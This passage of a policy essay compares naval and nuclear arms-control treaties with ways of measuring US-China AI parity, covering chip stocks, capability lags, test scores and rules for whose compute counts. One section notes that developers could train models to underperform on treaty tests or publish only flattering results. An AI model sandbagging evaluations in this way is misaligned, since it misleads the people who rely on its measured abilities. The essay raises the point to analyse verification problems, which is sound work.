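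Maurer describes several readings of this history. In one, the 1922 treaty promoted peace by limiting both battleships and bases, which made it harder for either side to attack across the Pacific. Critics of disarmament point out that the interwar agreements failed to prevent the Second World War, while its supporters answer that the agreements never went far enough. Others see the treaties as a form of competition, in which the United States and Britain secured a favourable ratio while Japan looked for advantages within the limits and also cheated on them. Sceptics doubt that arms control changes much, because it tends to ratify the existing balance.

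The last view underrates the Washington Treaty, which made its members abandon ships they were already building. The race in capital ships stopped for well over a decade, and the three Pacific powers did not fight one another while the limits lasted. But Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and the ratio did nothing to settle the dispute over China that later led to war with the United States.

Events after the limits ended fit the commitment problem better. In July 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of the US Navy by about 70%. Japanese leaders could see that their position at sea would soon collapse, and they attacked before most of the new ships were ready. An American oil embargo gave them another reason to hurry. The treaties had delayed a shift in power that came quickly once they were gone. The long delay gave politicians a chance to settle the underlying dispute, but they did not take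 it.

### The freeze on missile launchers

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other with nuclear weapons, and both were still building more. In a 1967 letter, President Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier that both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer (quoted in Perkovich, *No Losers*). The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's missile defences to two sites with 100 launchers each (*SALT Treaties*). The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles for five years.

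A launcher is the underground silo or submarine tube that holds a missile. The agreement's text, in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), sets no total for land-based launchers but forbids both sides to start building new fixed ones after 1 July 1972. The usual totals, 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, come from the accompanying commentary and also appear in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Soviet figure is an estimate that includes silos still under construction.

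| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total, 1972 | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |

Either side could reach the higher submarine figure only by retiring one older launcher for each new one. The freeze therefore preserved a Soviet lead of about 38% in total launchers.

The United States had several reasons to accept this. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, said that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, so the Soviet lead might have grown without an agreement. The notes also acknowledged that "perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers". The agreement left out heavy bombers, in which the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO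 allies built more of their own, but the United States rejected the claim.

### More warheads on the same launchers

The Interim Agreement allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. The United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. According to the briefing notes, this would increase the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding any launchers.

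MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys only 500 silos and has nothing left against the opponent's remaining 500 missiles. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. The two sides start with equal numbers of launchers in both cases, but in the second case whichever strikes first wins the exchange of land-based missiles. Submarines made such an attack much less tempting in practice, because the attacker could not find them all.

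The Soviet Union soon deployed MIRVs too, and its larger missiles could carry more of them. American negotiators had tried to prevent this by barring the conversion of silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones. The two delegations agreed that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10–15%, but they never agreed on how large a heavy missile was, so the Americans issued their own definition. The Soviet Union later put the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, into modified silos.

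The number of launchers was a reasonable measure of missile strength when each missile carried one warhead. Once missiles carried several, the launcher numbers that the freeze held constant became a less accurate measure every year.

### Congress demands equal numbers

Many in Congress disliked the unequal totals. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it also asked the president, through an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Jackson was concerned about the size of Soviet missiles as well as their number. But the United States had more warheads at the time, so a demand for equality could have favoured either side, depending on what the negotiators counted.

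President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It gave each country the same ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, which would fall to 2,250. Each side could also have no more than 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), of which at most 820 could be land-based, and no land-based missile could carry more than ten warheads.

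SALT II set equal totals but allowed differences within them. The Soviet Union could keep 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles, while the United States had no equivalent and was not allowed to build any. At ten warheads each, those missiles alone could carry 3,080 warheads. Critics in Washington therefore argued that the treaty was unequal. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. Both governments largely observed its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986.

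Domestic politics also pushed competition into weapons that the treaties did not limit. Perkovich explains that American presidents usually need military leaders to endorse an arms agreement, and win that endorsement by paying for other weapons. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the SALT talks were being used to "sandbag the Congress" into heavy additional spending.

### Arms control as a way to gain advantage

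States may sign a limit hoping it will help them win. Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control: to disarm, to stabilize the balance, and to gain an advantage over a rival. He finds that governments usually pursue more than one at once. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that a deal could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

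Missile defence is Maurer's main example. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually make the US system much better than the Soviet one, and they wanted to build 12 sites. But the first phase survived the Senate only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard then supported strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the small number of sites Congress was willing to fund. When Congress seemed willing to fund more, they pressed for a four-to-one American advantage. The final treaty allowed both countries the same number of sites, but it permitted research and some testing, and either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at risk.

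Some of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's supporters in Washington wanted to restrict missile defences permanently, while others wanted to hold the Soviet Union back until America was ready to build. This disagreement helped the treaty pass, but it also left some backers waiting for a chance to leave. The United States withdrew in 2002, even though Russia was complying. Maurer's evidence is strongest for the American side, where he can draw on internal records, and he acknowledges that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

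The same motive can prevent an agreement altogether. Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that each government wants the deal that leaves it strongest and worries that seeming eager to negotiate will lead its rival to demand concessions elsewhere.

### The end of New START

Later treaties counted warheads as well as launchers. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and also limited their missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, so the warhead total was partly a convention. Both countries had met the limits by 2018. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures.

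New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its limits for a year, but Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China. China refuses to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and Russia has replied that if China is included, Britain and France should be too.

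Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that American officials denied any informal agreement to keep to the limits. By August, the two governments were not discussing the subject, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

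Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Kimball wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers.

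The second half of his proposal addresses the quickest way to expand an arsenal, which is to load spare warheads onto missiles that carry fewer than they could. The United States and Russia both have such missiles and keep spare warheads in storage. Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use what *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, called "breakaway nuclear capability". He was apparently referring to these spare warheads.

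At the end of September, nearly eight months after New START expired, DeCamp found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. Perhaps neither wants a larger force at present. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon is considering putting less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them, which could weaken the case for a larger force. The plan would also give a larger role to tactical nuclear weapons, which New START never limited. But eight months is a short time to judge by, and a modest increase in warheads would be hard to detect without inspections.

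### What made ships and launchers countable

Capital ships were easy to count because they were few, huge and slow to build. The Washington Treaty listed by name every existing ship that each power could keep, 70 in all. It defined the tonnage of each new ship as its weight when ready for sea with its crew, weapons and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and how large the ship would be. Governments had to remove the guns, ammunition and other essential equipment from ships they gave up within set periods, then sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets. The treaty had no inspectors, since a government could hardly hide a battleship, though it could misstate the ship's weight.

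Missile silos had some of the same advantages. They were large, fixed in place and took a long time to build, so satellites could find them. SALT I relied on such "national technical means" of verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal anything from them. The United States had wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles, partly because they would be hard to verify, but it gave up this demand to get an agreement.

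The two treaties differed in how tightly they limited improvements to the weapons they counted. With a few exceptions, the naval powers could not give an existing battleship larger guns or thicker side armour, and they could add no more than 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines. A ton of battleship in 1930 was therefore still fairly similar to a ton in 1922. SALT I let each side replace the missile in a silo with a better one, and satellites could not count the warheads under its nose cone. New START solved that problem with on-site inspections.

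## What AI parity could mean

Parity means rough equality on a stated measure. The naval powers compared capital ship tonnage, and Washington and Moscow compared launchers and later warheads. Governments have no customary measure for AI. Depending on what analysts count, the United States leads China by a ratio of 3:1, 10:1 or more than 25:1, by about eight months, or by 3%.

### Inputs, capabilities and effects

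AI parity could be measured by inputs, capabilities or effects. Inputs are the stock of chips, the FLOP used in the largest training run, electricity and researchers. Capabilities are what finished systems can do. Analysts express them as a score across many tests, as the length of task a system can complete, or as a capability lag, which is how many months ago the leader had the follower's current abilities. Effects are what a state gets from AI, such as revenue or military strength.

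A good treaty measure would track power, because limiting anything else would not remove the fear of a power shift. A state's rival should be able to observe the measure, and the state should not be able to improve its figure without changing its real strength. A unit of the measure should also represent about as much power in five years as it does today.

| Measure | Tracks power? | Can a rival observe it? | Hard to game? | Stable meaning? |
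|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | Fairly well | Large sites, yes; hidden chips, no | Fairly | No, because methods improve |
| Largest training run | Poorly | Only with the developer's records | No | No, because methods improve |
| Electricity for AI | Roughly | Often | Fairly | No, because chips change |
| Researchers | Roughly | Roughly | No | Fairly |
| Test scores and capability lag | Well, for the skills tested | Only for released systems | No | No, because tests become too easy and progress changes speed |
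| Length of task completed | Well, for the skills tested | Only for released systems | No | Fairly |
| Revenue and economic use | Well, for economic power | Mostly | Fairly | Fairly |
| Military use | Best of all | Hardly | Fairly | Fairly |

No measure does well on everything. Broadly, the closer a measure comes to military power itself, the less a rival can see of it.

### Counting American and Chinese chips

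Most analysts now count chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The United States' lead over China in AI chips is larger when measured by computing power than by number of chips, because American chips are faster on average. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counted every AI chip as one and forecast 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, or about 3:1. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put the ratio of computing power somewhere between 9:1 and 12:1.

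The newest estimate of China's share of AI compute is lower than two counts from 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, used customs records to trace where chips ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, which is a ratio of about 7:1. The 2025 counts gave roughly 5:1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, and a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security found 74% and 14%.

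These estimates differ partly because they cover different chips, and partly because some count chips by location and others by owner, which matters for data centres abroad. The Chinese figures are also much less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) calls its Chinese data "lower-bound estimates" because they include only verified systems.

Smuggling adds a large error to estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which puts China's total near 2 million. If the United States had 20 million, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 10:1 on the middle estimate, about 12:1 on the low one and about 7:1 on the high one. Much of the evidence comes from public indictments and journalism,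 so it depends on which smugglers were caught.

Estimates of how many chips China makes also differ. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites another SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million of the silicon pieces that go into its chips but finish only 200,000–300,000 chips, because it lacked enough advanced memory. A treaty would have to specify whether unfinished chips count.

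Even an accurate count in H100-equivalents would be an incomplete measure, because peak speed is only one part of a chip's performance. The specifications of Huawei's Ascend 910C are close to the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers concluded that it performs only 60% as well. China would therefore have reason to object that the count overstates its chips' actual performance.

Other inputs give a different ranking. McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, data and electricity generation. Electricity is easier to observe than chips, but the same amount of power can support different amounts of computing. Epoch AI expects the power capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to double by early 2028 while its computing power rises by about three-quarters.

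### Stocks and sales

A ratio can apply to the chips each country has (a stock) or to the chips each acquires in a year (a flow), and the two ratios can differ widely. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, a ratio of more than 25:1. The gap in new chips between countries is smaller than this gap between companies, because China also imports and smuggles in chips.

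Production is growing so fast that the compute a state acquires each year soon determines how much it has in total. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in the latest year make up 60% of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). Suppose two states have 10 units and 1 unit of compute, and acquire more at a ratio of 25:1. If the leader adds 15 units in a year, the follower adds 0.6, and the ratio of their total compute rises from 10:1 to about 16:1.

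In January 2026, after deciding to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, the US government created a flow ratio. Its rules allowed Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan think this could permit as many as 2 million sales, while the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates up to 1 million.

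An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100. Suppose again that the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. If American customers buy 4 million H200s and nothing else, and Chinese customers buy 2 million, the stocks become 24 million and 4 million, and the ratio falls from 10:1 to 6:1. But American customers also buy newer chips, which the rule does not cover. If they bought 20 million H100-equivalents in total, the stocks would be 40 million and 4 million, and the ratio would still be 10:1. The 2:1 rule could therefore narrow the American lead or leave it unchanged, depending on how many other chips American customers buy.

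Phillips-Robins and Tan want the US government to manage the ratio of total stocks instead, and suggest a target of 8:1 or 9:1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing exports only while the American lead is at least 10:1, as estimated each year by the intelligence agencies. An error in that estimate would affect a whole year of orders, and the chips would last for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan call such problems "thorny but not insoluble". They advise governments to decide in advance which kind of error would do less harm.

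### National totals and the largest cluster

A country's total compute also doesn't determine how much it can put into one project. Suppose one country has 14 million chips split evenly among 50 organisations, or 280,000 each, while another has 4.6 million but puts 500,000 of them in a single cluster. The second country has about a third as many chips, but it has the larger cluster and can train the larger model.

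CSIS argues that national totals of compute are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to match the leading American ones. CSIS judged that China could already match training runs on 100,000 chips and might keep up as American clusters grew to several hundred thousand. But if training a single model takes millions of chips by 2030, the national total would become a constraint again.

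So far, the largest visible sites don't support the idea that China has closed the gap this way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China could still combine several sites for one training run, and CSIS warns that it might disguise a large cluster as an aluminium smelter or another energy-intensive industrial site. Imports could also narrow the gap quickly. In McGuire's scenario, China buys 3 million H200s in a year and four companies share them equally. Each could then build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when McGuire wrote.

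A 10:1 American lead in chips is not necessarily a 10:1 lead in the compute available for frontier research. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. Much of it is used to recommend posts and advertisements, improve search results or serve other cloud customers.

The size of the largest training run is a poor guide to capability at the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, the American model Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, nearly 90 times as much as the May 2025 version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, yet R1 scored higher on Epoch's index of capabilities. Grok 3 came out about three months earlier, which explains only some of the difference. Developers also rarely publish their training compute, so the figures for many leading models are guesses.

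### How far Chinese models lag

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI modelled the chance that model *i* succeeds at task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. It estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then compared how the abilities of the best American and Chinese models changed over time.

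On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times DeepSeek V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 should solve it about 7% of the time.

Other assessments of the same model reached different results. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was roughly level with American models two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Britain's AI Security Institute found that on hacking tasks, V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

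The length of a lag also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the leader releases a model on 1 January that scores 100 and another on 1 July that scores 120, and the follower releases one on 1 December that scores 115. The follower is 11 months behind when compared with the leader's last weaker model, and five months behind when compared with the first stronger one. A straight line between the leader's two models reaches 115 in mid-May, which gives a lag of six and a half months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers this smoothed measure, as does CAISI.

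Reports that express the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage can make it seem almost closed. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, which Caixin Global (2026) described as near parity. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

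A gap of 3% and a lag of eight months can both be correct. If the best American models scored 94% on a test eight months ago and 97% now, a Chinese model at 94% is three points and eight months behind. Easy tests make differences between models look small. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, but they scored 71% and 32% on a hard set of hacking problems. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which came out in July, did much worse at hacking than its general reputation suggested. It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government worried about cyberattack would care far more about this gap than one in mathematics.

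The trend is also in dispute. Many of these reports described a narrowing gap, but Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Even if the lag stays constant, its effect depends on the pace of progress. An eight-month lag may leave two states almost equal when progress is slow, but may not when progress is very fast.

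Measuring the length of the tasks that a system can complete avoids some of these problems. Length is the time a skilled person would need, so an hour means much the same from year to year, and the scale has no maximum. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023, and newer models have gone well beyond that. But the tasks are mostly software work, and the longer they are, the more expensive it is to time people doing them.

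### Why test scores are hard to put in a treaty

Suppose two states agreed that neither would build a system above a certain score. Developers, who now compete for high scores, would then want low ones. A developer could train its model to fail certain tasks or provide a weaker version for testing. Results also depend on how long the model may work and what software surrounds it. CAISI notes that, for reasons like these, its scores on one well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', even though it isn't trying to understate any model's ability.

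If a treaty instead entitled the weaker state to catch up to a stated level, that state would again gain from underperforming. A state trying to deter its rival would want to look strong, and it could train its models on the test questions or publish only flattering results. The difference between DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight need not involve cheating, but it shows how much the choice of tests matters.

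CAISI guards against this by including non-public tests and committing to its set of tests before seeing the results. These measures work for a government agency that only wants to inform its own side. In a treaty, the state whose model failed a secret test would want to see the questions, and once the questions were known, developers could prepare for them.

Unreleased systems are a bigger obstacle. CAISI compares publicly released models, and it could run DeepSeek V4 itself on cloud chips because anyone can download the model. But in April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says Chinese laboratories also seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. CSIS thinks the United States might discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen. That delay would be longer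 than China's measured lag, so tests of released models cannot rule out that China has already caught up in secret.

### Economic and military use

States fear what a rival can do with AI, so measures of AI's effects come closest to what a limit should control. Anthropic, which sells AI and favours tighter export controls, says the United States and China compete partly on domestic adoption and worldwide distribution. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

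Revenue is the easiest effect to measure. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. This is another 10:1 ratio, but it probably understates how much people use Chinese AI, because the companies let anyone download many of their models and charge little for others.

Military use would be the most relevant measure of parity, but it is the hardest to observe. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and expects that a state could deploy a new capability within weeks. A limit that depended on observing military use would come too late to prevent a shift in power, though it could still restrict the drones and other equipment that armed forces need to exploit AI.

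| What is compared | Date | United States compared with China |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips (CSIS) | End of 2025, forecast | 3:1 |
| Computing power since 2022 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 7:1 |
| Total computing power (Phillips-Robins and Tan) | April 2026 | 9:1 to 12:1 |
| AI revenue of leading firms (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | About 10:1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger (Epoch AI) | November 2026 | 14:1 |
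| New compute from Nvidia and Huawei (Epoch AI) | 2026, forecast | More than 25:1 |
| Capability lag (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Test scores (China Daily) | October 2026 | About 3% |

Each government could cite a figure here that suits its argument. China could point to chips and demand the right to build more, while the United States could point to test scores and reply that the two countries are already nearly equal.

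### The cruiser yardstick of 1929

Naval negotiators faced a similar problem with cruisers. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes. The United States had few bases abroad and wanted large, long-range ones with 8-inch guns. In April 1929 Hugh Gibson, the American delegate at disarmament talks in Geneva, suggested a formula to convert different ships into "equivalent tonnage" by adjusting for their age, size and guns. Newspapers called it the yardstick.

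The hard part was choosing the weights. Suppose one navy has 18 new cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, or 180,000 tons, and another has 30 cruisers of 7,000 tons with 6-inch guns, or 210,000 tons. If each ton of the second navy's ships counts as 0.9, that navy has 189,000 equivalent tons and is ahead, but at 0.8 it has 168,000 and is behind. Under a ceiling, a government can build more if the formula gives its ships a low value, so technical arguments about guns were also arguments about how much each navy could build.

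The London Treaty of 1930 contained no general formula, but it kept one exchange rate. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that it gave up, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. A heavy cruiser displaced 10,000 tons, so a ton of light cruiser counted as about two-thirds of a ton of heavy cruiser. If the United States made all three exchanges, its total cruiser tonnage would match Britain's at 339,000 tons. The rate made sense as part of a political bargain, whether or not it reflected the ships' relative fighting value.

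The H100-equivalent measures chips by speed alone. Adding memory and real-world performance would make it more accurate but would give negotiators more weights to dispute. They could also dispute the weights in CAISI's index, which counts hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. A government that feared cyberweapons might want hacking to count for half.

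### Whether AI has an equivalent of tonnage

Some opponents of AI treaties think the search for a measure is hopeless. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They say the AI model Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument.

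1. A useful limit needs a quantity that corresponds to power and that the other side can check.
2. The number of parameters in a model, the adjustable values inside it, does not reveal how capable the model is.
3. One model can write a legal brief, plan a phishing campaign and help design a protein, with "no inspectable change in inventory".
4. Outsiders cannot tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it.
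5. Chip-hours, trained models, talent and electricity are what states really compete over, and none of them suits inspections or ceilings.
6. A limit would therefore restrain only the state that chose to honour it.

The point about parameters is correct but irrelevant, because the main proposals would cap chips or training FLOP. The point about research is stronger, because a ban on certain lines of research, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would depend on interviews and informants, and nobody could count violations by satellite.

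The claim about ceilings is overstated for chips. Epoch AI worked out Horinger's capacity from satellite images, company statements and the cooling equipment on the roofs. It dated the opening of individual buildings partly from the motion of cooling fans and the cars parked outside. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible part of AI and want strict export controls on it. They can reply that a seller needs to watch only its own customers, whereas a treaty would require an estimate of all the chips China has, including those it makes at home. But a government that can track chips well enough to deny them to a rival has already done part of the counting.

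R Street's naval example doesn't support its argument about verification. R Street blames the failure of the Washington Treaty partly on the difficulty of checking compliance, but Japan left openly, and the other powers could not make it stay even though they could count its battleships. R Street's second example, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme after 1972, supports the argument much better. Hidden AI research would resemble that programme more closely than hidden data centres would.

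Tonnage was also a poorer measure of naval strength than the comparison suggests. It ignored fuel and distance from base, and it treated well-designed and badly designed ships of the same tonnage as equal. It worked tolerably because the treaty also limited guns, armour and bases. A cap on compute could likewise be useful if other rules covered the most important things it left out.

Compute has two weaknesses as a basis for arms limits that warship tonnage did not have. A ceiling on chips would also restrict hospitals, factories and scientists, whereas limits on battleships took nothing from the public because battleships had no civilian use. Better methods also steadily increase what each chip can do, while the value of a ton of warship changed slowly.

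The closer the agreed ratio is to parity, the more precisely states need to count each other's compute. The Washington Treaty could list 70 ships by name, but compute is harder to count. Uncertainty about smuggling alone puts China's stock at the end of 2025 anywhere from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. When the United States has roughly ten times as much, an error of that size doesn't change who is ahead. If the two countries agreed to equal stocks, the same error could hide a lead of 80%.

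## Whose compute counts

Before the parties to a treaty could calculate a ratio, they would have to agree which AI chips belong to which state, even if they had a perfect count of the world's chips. An American company may own chips in Abu Dhabi and rent them to a company from Shanghai. A treaty could count those chips as Emirati, American or Chinese, or add them to the total of a whole alliance.

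### Four counting rules

In a hypothetical case, state A has 60 units of compute at home. Its companies own another 20 units in neutral countries and rent 4 of them to companies from a rival state, B. A's allies own 10 units, and B has 6 at home.

| Rule | Chips count towards | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The state they are in | 60 | 6 | 10:1 |
| Owner | The owner's home state | 60 + 20 = 80 | 6 | 13.3:1 |
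| User | The user's home state | 80 − 4 = 76 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 7.6:1 |
| Alliance | The owner's alliance | 80 + 10 = 90 | 6 | 15:1 |

If a treaty allowed A up to ten times as much compute as B, both would already comply under the territory rule. Under the owner rule, A would have to give up 20 units unless B grew to 8 units. Under the alliance rule, A's side would have to give up 30 units unless B grew to 9 units. Under the user rule, A could grow from 76 units to 100. A would therefore argue for counting by user, and B for counting by alliance.

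Under a freeze, each state would also care about what the rule leaves out. A freeze by territory would let A's companies keep building in neutral countries. If they added 60 units there, the ratio by owner would rise to 23:1 without any violation. B's companies could also rent more compute abroad. A freeze by owner would stop A's companies from building abroad but would still let B's companies rent more. If the freeze were by user, B's companies could not rent more, but A's allies could still build. The parties could also combine rules. For example, counting compute by user and treating A's alliance as one side gives 86 units to 10, or 8.6:1.

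B has good reason to object to the user rule. A's government could order its companies to cancel B's rentals, which would cut the compute B uses from 10 units to 6 overnight. The ratio by user would rise from 7.6:1 to 13.3:1, although no chip had moved or changed owner. A faces a similar risk with its 20 units abroad, because a host government could seize them. Counting by territory is crude, but it comes closest to measuring what each state could still use in a crisis.

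### American chips in the Gulf

Counting compute by location and counting it by owner give very different results. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025 and less than 5% in the European Union. By owner, one American company, Google, holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than recent estimates give for all of China.

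In a comparison of ten countries, the United Arab Emirates was the fastest place to build a large data centre. It typically takes about 22 months there from approval to operation, against 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A freeze that covered only American and Chinese territory would therefore give companies a strong reason to build in the Gulf.

The Emirati figure leaves out delays from the war with Iran. The Iranian military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE, an OpenAI data centre, so the United States cannot rely on chips there as it can on chips in Texas. Counting the Emirati chips in full as American would overstate American strength, but ignoring them would let the United States expand its compute outside the treaty.

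Even "owner" needs a definition, because one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may guard the site, while their customers do the computing. The US export control agency had to choose among these parties when it wrote the most detailed rules so far for counting compute.

### The Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule to control where advanced AI chips could go. The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely cut off. All other countries faced limits on how many they could buy.

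The unit was total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so dividing a TPP figure by 15,800 converts it into H100-equivalents.

| Limit outside the partner group | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by one buyer in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
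| Country allocation, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

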